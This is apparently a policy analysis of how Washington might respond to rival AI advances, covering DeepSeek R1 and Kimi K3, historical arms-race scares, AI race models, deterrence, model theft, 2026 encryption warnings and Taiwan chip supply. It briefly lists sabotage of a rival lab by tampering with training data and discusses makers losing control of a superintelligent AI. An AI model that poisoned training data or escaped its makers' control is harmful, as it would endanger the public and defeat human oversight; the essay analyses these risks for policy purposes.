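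The argument over export controls was harder to settle because both sides could cite R1 as evidence. Critics said it showed that China could match American models without the best chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and would have done better with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money. Supporters had the better argument, because even an efficient developer benefits from more chips. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also doubted that DeepSeek threatened Nvidia or export controls as much as many people assumed.

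### Did a state AGI program follow?

DeepSeek R1 did not trigger a state AGI program in the United States in 2025. The government set no research goals for the leading AI companies, took no shares in them and did not begin building AGI itself. In July the Pentagon offered Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements like Anthropic's, but only as a customer buying AI for military use.

The closest candidate for a state AGI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a system for training AI models and running experiments. The government directs this work, but the aim is faster scientific discovery, not AI that can do most intellectual work. The mission also came ten months after R1,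 and private companies continued to build the frontier models.

R1 did little by the test for a trigger. The H20 restriction was new, but officials had considered it before R1 and dropped it within three months of imposing it. The bans on using DeepSeek on government devices lasted longer, but they gave the state no power over American developers. Federal control over those developers rose sharply only in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could break into computers.

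### Why did the government not do more?

One explanation is that R1 was a commercial product, and cheap software from a rival is less frightening than a weapon. Trump's first remarks support this, since he called R1 "a positive" and probably would not have said that about a new Chinese missile. The House committee did describe DeepSeek as a weapon, but its evidence was about spying, propaganda and copied technology. Washington might react differently to evidence of a military breakthrough.

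American companies also responded quickly. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31 and let people use it for free, and Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning on February 24. In early February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, mostly on AI infrastructure. These announcements help explain why the alarm faded, but not Trump's first reaction, which came before them.

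The administration's preference for deregulation explains that reaction better. Four days before the crash, Trump had ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI, so a shock from China fitted a policy he had already chosen. However, the administration's dislike of regulation did not stop it from forcing Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026, when officials thought a particular model was dangerous.

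Experts also disagreed about how large an advance R1 was. Even after the *Nature* paper came out, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed it, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. In September 2025 the government's testing unit, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. But this disagreement probably mattered little, because the House committee took the advance very seriously and its main recommendations were still about chips.

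The most important reason Washington did not start a state AGI program may be that private companies were already doing its work. In 1941 no company was going to build an atomic bomb by itself, so the government had to pay for one. In 2025 several American companies were racing to build AGI with their investors' money. Officials who feared losing to China could help these companies, and a single national project might have slowed them down.

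### Did later Chinese models get a stronger reaction?

In 2025, each new Chinese model seemed to alarm Washington less, as one would expect if it had grown used to Chinese advances. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and within days the administration agreed to resume H20 sales.

By June 2026 officials were holding back even from steps they had prepared. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a license. The administration delayed the additions to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department had added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but by June 26 it had gone eight months without adding any, according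 to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). The Pentagon was less hesitant, and in June it added Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers, to its list of Chinese military companies.

The alarm returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as close to the newest American systems and reports that some people in Silicon Valley feared the gap had shrunk to weeks. Technology shares fell again. Sacks cited the new model, as he had cited R1, to warn against regulating American companies. According to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026), the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and Gary Marcus questioned the huge sums that American companies were spending.

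This time, officials also threatened the Chinese developer. Within days they were again considering ways to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a full ban would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download. Milder options included purchasing restrictions and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

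On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that companies that copied models this way could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List. According to Calcalist, Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge, arguing that developers in both countries commonly use distillation (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Fable had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared, which left little time for large-scale copying but does not rule it out.

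Washington's response to K3 was therefore harsher than its response to R1, at least in words. In 2025 Trump had presented DeepSeek's efficiency as something to learn from, but in 2026 his officials called Moonshot's methods theft. Besides the change in the models' quality, Mythos had led officials to treat frontier models as possible weapons, and American businesses had begun to choose Chinese models because they were cheaper. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) describes the resulting pressure on the president.

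The Trump administration was also increasing its control over American developers that week, but it was trying to limit cyberattacks rather than respond to K3, which had come out only on July 16. CNBC reported on July 17, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest American models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

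The next major restriction, which the Commerce Department issued on November 16, again concerned chips. It aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify the end users, and chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries need additional licenses, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule addresses what Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing in Thailand. But the House had already passed a bill on remote access, and the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

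Diplomacy had also slowed the government's response. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump left for Asia on the day of the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

By then Moonshot had released another model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model scored above even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index. Moonshot planned to make the parameters public on November 4. The November rule on rented chips came too late to affect this model's training, though it could slow the company's next model.

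## What if there were evidence that a rival had a military AI breakthrough?

DeepSeek R1 was a surprise, but anyone could download the model and test it. Evidence of a rival's military breakthrough would probably reach the president in a classified briefing, based on intercepted messages, satellite pictures of data centers or the word of a single informant. Outside experts and most members of Congress could not check it. Officials who wanted a larger American program would have reason to present the worst case, and the rival might be bluffing.

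American leaders acted on this kind of evidence twice in the mid-twentieth century. Both times the rival was much further behind than they thought.

### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938, German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and after occupying Czechoslovakia it stopped selling uranium from the mines there. Refugee scientists in the United States and Britain concluded that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. In 1942, leaders of the American project thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

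In fact, the German army had decided early that year that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued small reactor experiments, none of which produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large program, and American investigators confirmed this in November from papers they found in Strasbourg, but work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project when he learned that the Germans were not building a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. The United States first tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered, then used it against Japan. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk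 in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later statement that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

Starting the project was still reasonable given the evidence available in 1941, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the fear that led to the project had little influence on when it ended, because by 1944 the government had built the factories and had another enemy to defeat.

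### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of missile sites in their pictures proved little. In early 1960, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence, whose service stood to receive most of the new American missiles, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy.

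John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. President Eisenhower doubted this but could not rebut it in detail because he kept the photographs secret. By September 1961, satellite pictures had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

The "missile gap" existed but favored the United States, as Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961. The administration still sped up its missile programs, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Soviet leaders knew how far behind they were, which was one reason they sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

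The two scares produced different degrees of state control. The US government owned the atomic bomb plants and hired firms such as DuPont to run them, but it bought missiles under contract from the existing aerospace industry. AI today is closer to the missile case. A frightened government could start a crash program by paying the existing labs to pursue military goals, without first taking them over.

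### How does a race make disaster more likely?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.

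The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

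Suppose there are two teams, the enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. The model's formulas then give these results:

| What each team knows | What the winner does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | Takes full precautions | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Sets safety at half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Sets safety equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

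More knowledge therefore makes the race more dangerous on average, though not in every case. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If each knows only its own, the stronger team sets its safety at 0.8, wins, and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could drop all precautions and reach a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, it has to cut its own safety to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60 percent. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the weaker team cannot catch up even with no precautions. If the stronger team knows this, it can choose complete safety; otherwise it would run a 10 percent risk.

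The results also depend on how much the teams dislike each other. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 19 percent when teams know only their own capability and 23 percent when they know both teams' capabilities. The risk rises if capability matters less, because cutting corners is then a better way to win. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent with no information and 67 percent in the other two cases.

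In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government has the strongest reason to cut corners when it secretly learns that a rival is just behind or just ahead. This result depends partly on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption by letting luck play a part, and found that public knowledge of capabilities is then usually safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. Armstrong and colleagues' opposite result holds only when small leads are nearly decisive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy therefore does not reliably prevent a race.

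All these models assume that competitors either know the truth or know that they don't know it. In 1942 and 1960, evidence misled American officials. A false report that a rival was close could lead a government that was far ahead to take all the risks of a close race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. More than 300 participants played in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50 percent longer and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players took unsafe steps more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind seemed to have the same effect. But the researchers had planned to test other hypotheses, which the results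 did not support, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### The case for a crash program

The obvious response to a rival's breakthrough is to build faster. If advanced AI could defeat a nuclear power, no president would want an adversary to be the only one with it. A lead could also allow more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argues.

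*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that a rival would not wait for the project to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily find the site, missiles could reach it, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to attack whether it expected the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI.

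This objection is strongest against a project that openly aims at dominance. During the missile gap, the Soviet Union did not attack American missile factories, although it was far behind. But those factories were making more of a weapon that both sides already had. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AI could disable their nuclear forces, they would have more reason than the Soviets did to act before it was finished.

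### Sabotage and deterrence

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this danger could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would expect rivals to disable its project. Hendrycks and his coauthors believe the United States and China are already in this situation.

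They set out a ladder of actions that a state might take against a rival's project:

1. spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
2. secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on those sites
5. threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

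Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step means, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, which could reassure a rival that a site was only running ordinary services. They argue that hiding a project underground would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies could still get in.

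*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable.

Deterrence also requires good intelligence, which governments lacked in both historical cases. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment in Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. A year later, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying what was left of the supply, and 18 people died. By then, Germany had no serious bomb program to stop. The Allies were already at war with Germany, but a similar mistake between the United States and China could start a war.

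Another problem is that sabotage works best while a model is still in training. If the evidence showed that China already had a model with decisive military abilities, destroying the data center where it was trained might leave copies elsewhere. MAIM is therefore better suited to discouraging a breakthrough than to responding to one.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that they are reasons not to run it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman see three dangers that follow:

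- A rational rival might attack the project before it was finished.
- An AI able to defeat the world's strongest armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would probably also have improved so quickly that they had little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

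They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

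A report of a rival's breakthrough would weaken this belief. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which a rational government races. In it, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers the outcomes equally bad. The paper is therefore more convincing as a reason to avoid starting a race than as advice to a president who thinks one is already under way.

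Katzke and Futerman rely on verification to prevent that situation. They argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that satellites could see, and that even imperfect checks would be enough because both sides have so much to lose. They acknowledge that efficient training methods would make a secret project harder to find. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that no treaty will hold without verification and the threat of force. Inspectors would have to be at work before a report of a breakthrough arrived, because neither government would be likely to admit them during a crisis.

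### Stolen models

The evidence might instead show that a rival had stolen the parameters, or weights, of an American model. With enough chips, the rival could then run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards.

Theft would be a stronger argument for moving labs into secure government facilities than a breakthrough China made on its own, because it would expose weak security at the companies. For this reason, Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese spies to help bring about a government project. Officials could first require background checks and security clearances for people who work with the model weights. If that failed, they could award military contracts only to companies that work at a guarded site. The government would then decide who could work on the most advanced models, even if the companies still owned them.

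Hendrycks and colleagues consider this plan self-destructive. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies and that many others would struggle to get clearances. Excluding these researchers would send skilled people abroad. Protecting models against the most capable foreign intelligence services could take years, so they would settle for security that stops terrorists and disloyal employees. They worry more about someone publishing the weights, which would make a dangerous model permanently available to everyone.

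Their doubts about isolation have some support in history. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the guarded laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. Katzke and Futerman add that a single secure site would be easier to attack. They see a dilemma, since a rival will keep up if it can steal the work and may use force if it cannot.

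But if a superpower can steal the weights, there is also little point in spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a crash program, because the rival can copy the result. A president who chose to race would probably want the secure site as well, despite the delay.

The espionage discovered so far has not led officials to take over AI labs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The government prosecuted him but left lab security to the companies. The theft of weights from a model with military uses would be far more serious, but a secure site set up afterward would protect only later models.

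### The cryptography warnings of 2026

A small real example of secret technical evidence became public in December 2026. In this case, American companies had made discoveries about breaking encryption, and intelligence officials worried that China would steal them. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military networks, so a secret way to break it would give a military advantage.

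Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NSA and two other US offices made this public on December 2, when they announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

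Officials would not say which methods were at risk. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said his agency had learned of it through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The discovery was separate from the mathematical results that Anthropic had published two days before the American warning.

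*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected theories from outsiders, who had to guess. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that researchers had broken P-256, a method used across much of the internet. Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be, so this need not contradict VandeHei's report that the labs had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that could knock important systems offline.

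The public response was urgent, but it mostly told organizations to adopt protections they already planned to adopt. In private, the government had gone further. At the NSA's request, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking encryption, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding.

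Officials had restricted the release of models in the summer. Now they were influencing what the labs could study, which is closer to directing their work. The pause covered one narrow field, and the companies agreed to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that major companies and independent experts thought controls would harm national security.

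The government chose restraint because it believed the dangerous knowledge was still in American hands. If the NSA had learned that China already had the same discoveries, a pause would have protected much less. Officials would still have needed to replace the weak encryption, but they would also have had a reason to put the American labs back to work on breaking codes, this time for the government.

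## What would a blockade or war over Taiwan do to AI development?

A war over Taiwan would cut AI developers off from most of their new chips. If the chip factories stopped, a government would have much less choice about whether to speed up or slow down AI development than it would after a cyberattack or an accident. It would probably have to ration the chips already in the country.

### How much of an AI chip comes from Taiwan?

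An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 contains logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of fast memory. A step called advanced packaging joins them into a single part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that Taiwan physically makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI needs.

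The market research firm TrendForce gives lower figures because it also counts older processes that few AI chips use. It put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71 percent in 2021 and expects it to fall to 58 percent by 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*.

The fast memory comes mainly from South Korea, so a blockade of Taiwan would not stop its production. But TSMC does most of the packaging, nearly all of it in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. In an emergency, AI companies could therefore take over logic capacity now used for phone and laptop chips, but they could gain little packaging this way because they already use almost all of it.

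### What could factories elsewhere replace?

Arizona is the main alternative to Taiwan. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion there on 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In early December 2026, only one plant was producing chips, using a 4-nanometer process, the type used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the second plant should begin volume production of more advanced 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, two years after builders finished the structure. The third will get its first equipment in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and TSMC expects volume production there by the end of the decade.

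TSMC's first Arizona plant could supply a large share of the wafers needed for AI chips if Apple and its other customers gave up their capacity. TSMC originally planned for the plant to process 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut) a month. That is 240,000 a year, more than half of the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that AI chips used in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. But the dies would still need packaging, and TSMC only began early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Intel packages chips in New Mexico and could take on some of the work.

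Japan could replace little of the lost supply in the near term. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto makes older kinds of chips for cars and cameras, and Rapidus, which has heavy Japanese government support, hopes to begin mass production of 2-nanometer chips in 2027. Samsung and Intel can already make advanced logic chips, but engineers would need a year or more to adapt a design from TSMC's process to either company's.

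The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, which Taiwan has called impossible. The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects the United States to have less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production by 2029 (bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026)). Wccftech reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has put the US share of the company's 2-nanometer and newer chip production at about 30 percent, but only once all the Arizona plants are complete. The construction schedule makes Lien's forecast more believable than the administration's target.

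### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could use three levels of force against Taiwan, with very different effects on chip supply. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships and call this law enforcement. In a blockade, its military would close the island's ports and perhaps its airspace. An invasion would bring fighting to the island.

A quarantine might hardly affect chip exports at first, because chips are light and valuable and companies mostly send them by air. The mildest scenario in a study published by Rhodium Group, a research firm, lasts several weeks. After a series of deadly clashes, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, but American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident.

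A longer blockade would stop the factories by cutting off their electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Natural gas generates close to half its power, and its gas stocks would last less than two weeks. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 wargames that CSIS ran to study such a blockade, each covering up to 20 weeks. According to Defense News (2025), the organizers varied how much force China used, from coast guard inspections to missile strikes on American and Japanese bases. They also varied whether Japan joined in and how well Taiwan had protected its infrastructure.

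The report warned that Taiwan's electricity production might fall to 20 percent of normal, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking (Isegoria, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity*, 2025). Taiwan News reported that the blockade was likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. Wargames cannot show how probable a blockade is, and their results depend on rules the organizers chose. The energy finding is the most reliable because it depends on how much fuel the island stores and burns.

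An invasion would do the most lasting damage. CSIS had earlier run a wargame of a 2026 invasion 24 times. The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* praises the game for making its methods public, unlike most military wargames. China failed to take the island in most of the runs, but both sides lost many ships and aircraft. The chip factories might not survive even a successful defense. Chipmaking also depends on foreign machines, spare parts and engineers, so China could capture the factories and be unable to run them.

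In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with US intervention would cost the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of its output, in the first year. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives losses of 40 percent for Taiwan, 11 percent for China and 6.6 percent for the United States. Two years earlier, Bloomberg's economists had put the global cost at about $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade (MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024)).

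These estimates cover far more than AI. The 2024 models started with industries that use chips as direct inputs, which produce nearly $6 trillion a year, or 5.6 percent of the world's total (The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). Car plants would stop for lack of cheap chips, as some did during the 2021 shortage. An American president would therefore face an economic crisis as well as a shortage of AI chips, with many industries asking for help at once.

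### How close was a crisis in 2026?

China's activity near Taiwan in 2026 looked more like preparation for a quarantine than for an invasion. In June its coast guard began "law enforcement" patrols off the island's east coast. In August, Taiwan's navy and coast guard held their first joint drill in escorting a merchant ship through a blockade, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026).

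Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November 2026, the highest monthly total of the year but 27 percent below November 2025. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) also records two more coast guard patrols east of Taiwan that month, but no named exercise. Taiwan's defense minister said China had used an aircraft carrier group to practice keeping other forces out of the Western Pacific.

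Relations between Washington and Beijing were calmer. Trump and Xi Jinping extended their trade truce by two months in September (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, September 25, 2026*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi proposed cooperation on AI but warned of "great turbulence" if the United States mishandled Taiwan. Trump was still holding up a $14 billion arms package that he had called a possible "negotiating chip" (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026).

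Some of Taiwan's weapons were late because the American military was using the same rockets in its war with Iran, and manufacturers could not make enough for both (ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026)). Taiwan's politics may also raise tensions. The governing party, which Beijing distrusts, doubled its mayors and county heads from five to ten in local elections on November 28. Ha (*China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (2026)) thinks these gains make the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections.

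### How fast would computing power grow without Taiwan?

A war would slow the growth of computing power but not stop existing data centers, because their chips would keep running after deliveries stopped. Suppose the world's installed AI compute would normally triple in a year, so that companies would add 200 chips for every 100 in use. If 90 percent of those additions depended on Taiwan, companies could add only 20 after losing that supply, and compute would grow by 20 percent.

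The tripling is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and projects roughly the same growth in 2026, though its rougher calculation from spending gives a two- to threefold increase. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a slightly higher average of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. The 90 percent figure is less certain. It matches Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips, but nobody has measured how much new compute companies could install without the island.

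Companies would also have some chips they had bought but not yet switched on. By the end of 2025 they had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running. Installing the other 4 million would raise running compute by a quarter without any new production. The table's third column adds this reserve. The last column shows a future where Taiwan supplies only 70 percent of the additions, roughly what Wei's figure for the finished Arizona plants would imply.

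| Normal yearly growth | Taiwan supplies 90% | Taiwan supplies 90%, reserve installed | Taiwan supplies 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

Developers might therefore notice little in the first three months, while they installed chips they had already received. After that, the shortfall in compute would increase. If compute would otherwise have grown ninefold in two years, it would only double, even with the reserve.

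Chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year, if each fault hit a different chip. Technicians can fix many such faults, and operators short of parts could strip older machines. But if operators permanently lost 9 percent of their chips, growth of 1.2-fold would shrink to 1.1-fold.

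A government could stockpile hardware, but finished AI chips would soon be out of date because new ones have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Spare parts for machines already in use, or extra chip-packaging equipment outside Taiwan, would probably be a better use of the money.

Even undamaged factories would need about four months to resume chip deliveries after a blockade or war ended because, according to Epoch AI, they finish the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships. The wait could be far longer after an invasion. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC.

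The Iran war tested AI supply chains much less severely than a blockade or war over Taiwan would. It disrupted exports of natural gas and aluminum, but Epoch AI concluded that even a long conflict there would not greatly affect data center construction unless it escalated dramatically. Chipmakers can often find another supplier of gas or metal, but no other company could quickly replace TSMC.

### Who would get the chips?

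At first, chips would go to whoever paid the most. Hourly rents for chips had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026, when deliveries were normal. In a war, officials would probably not let the highest bidder take computing power the military wanted, and they could use the Defense Production Act to put military orders first.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough to make this practical. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, so the government could reach most of the supply through five companies. It could also find chips without taking them from the leading labs, because the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total. Meta, for example, used about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, according to outside estimates.

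The military would probably want to run existing models before it trained new ones. Commanders could use existing models immediately to sort intelligence, find flaws in enemy networks and plan supplies, while a new frontier model might arrive after the fighting had ended. Hospitals, banks and power companies under cyberattack would compete for the same chips, and a lab's next training run might not be a high priority.

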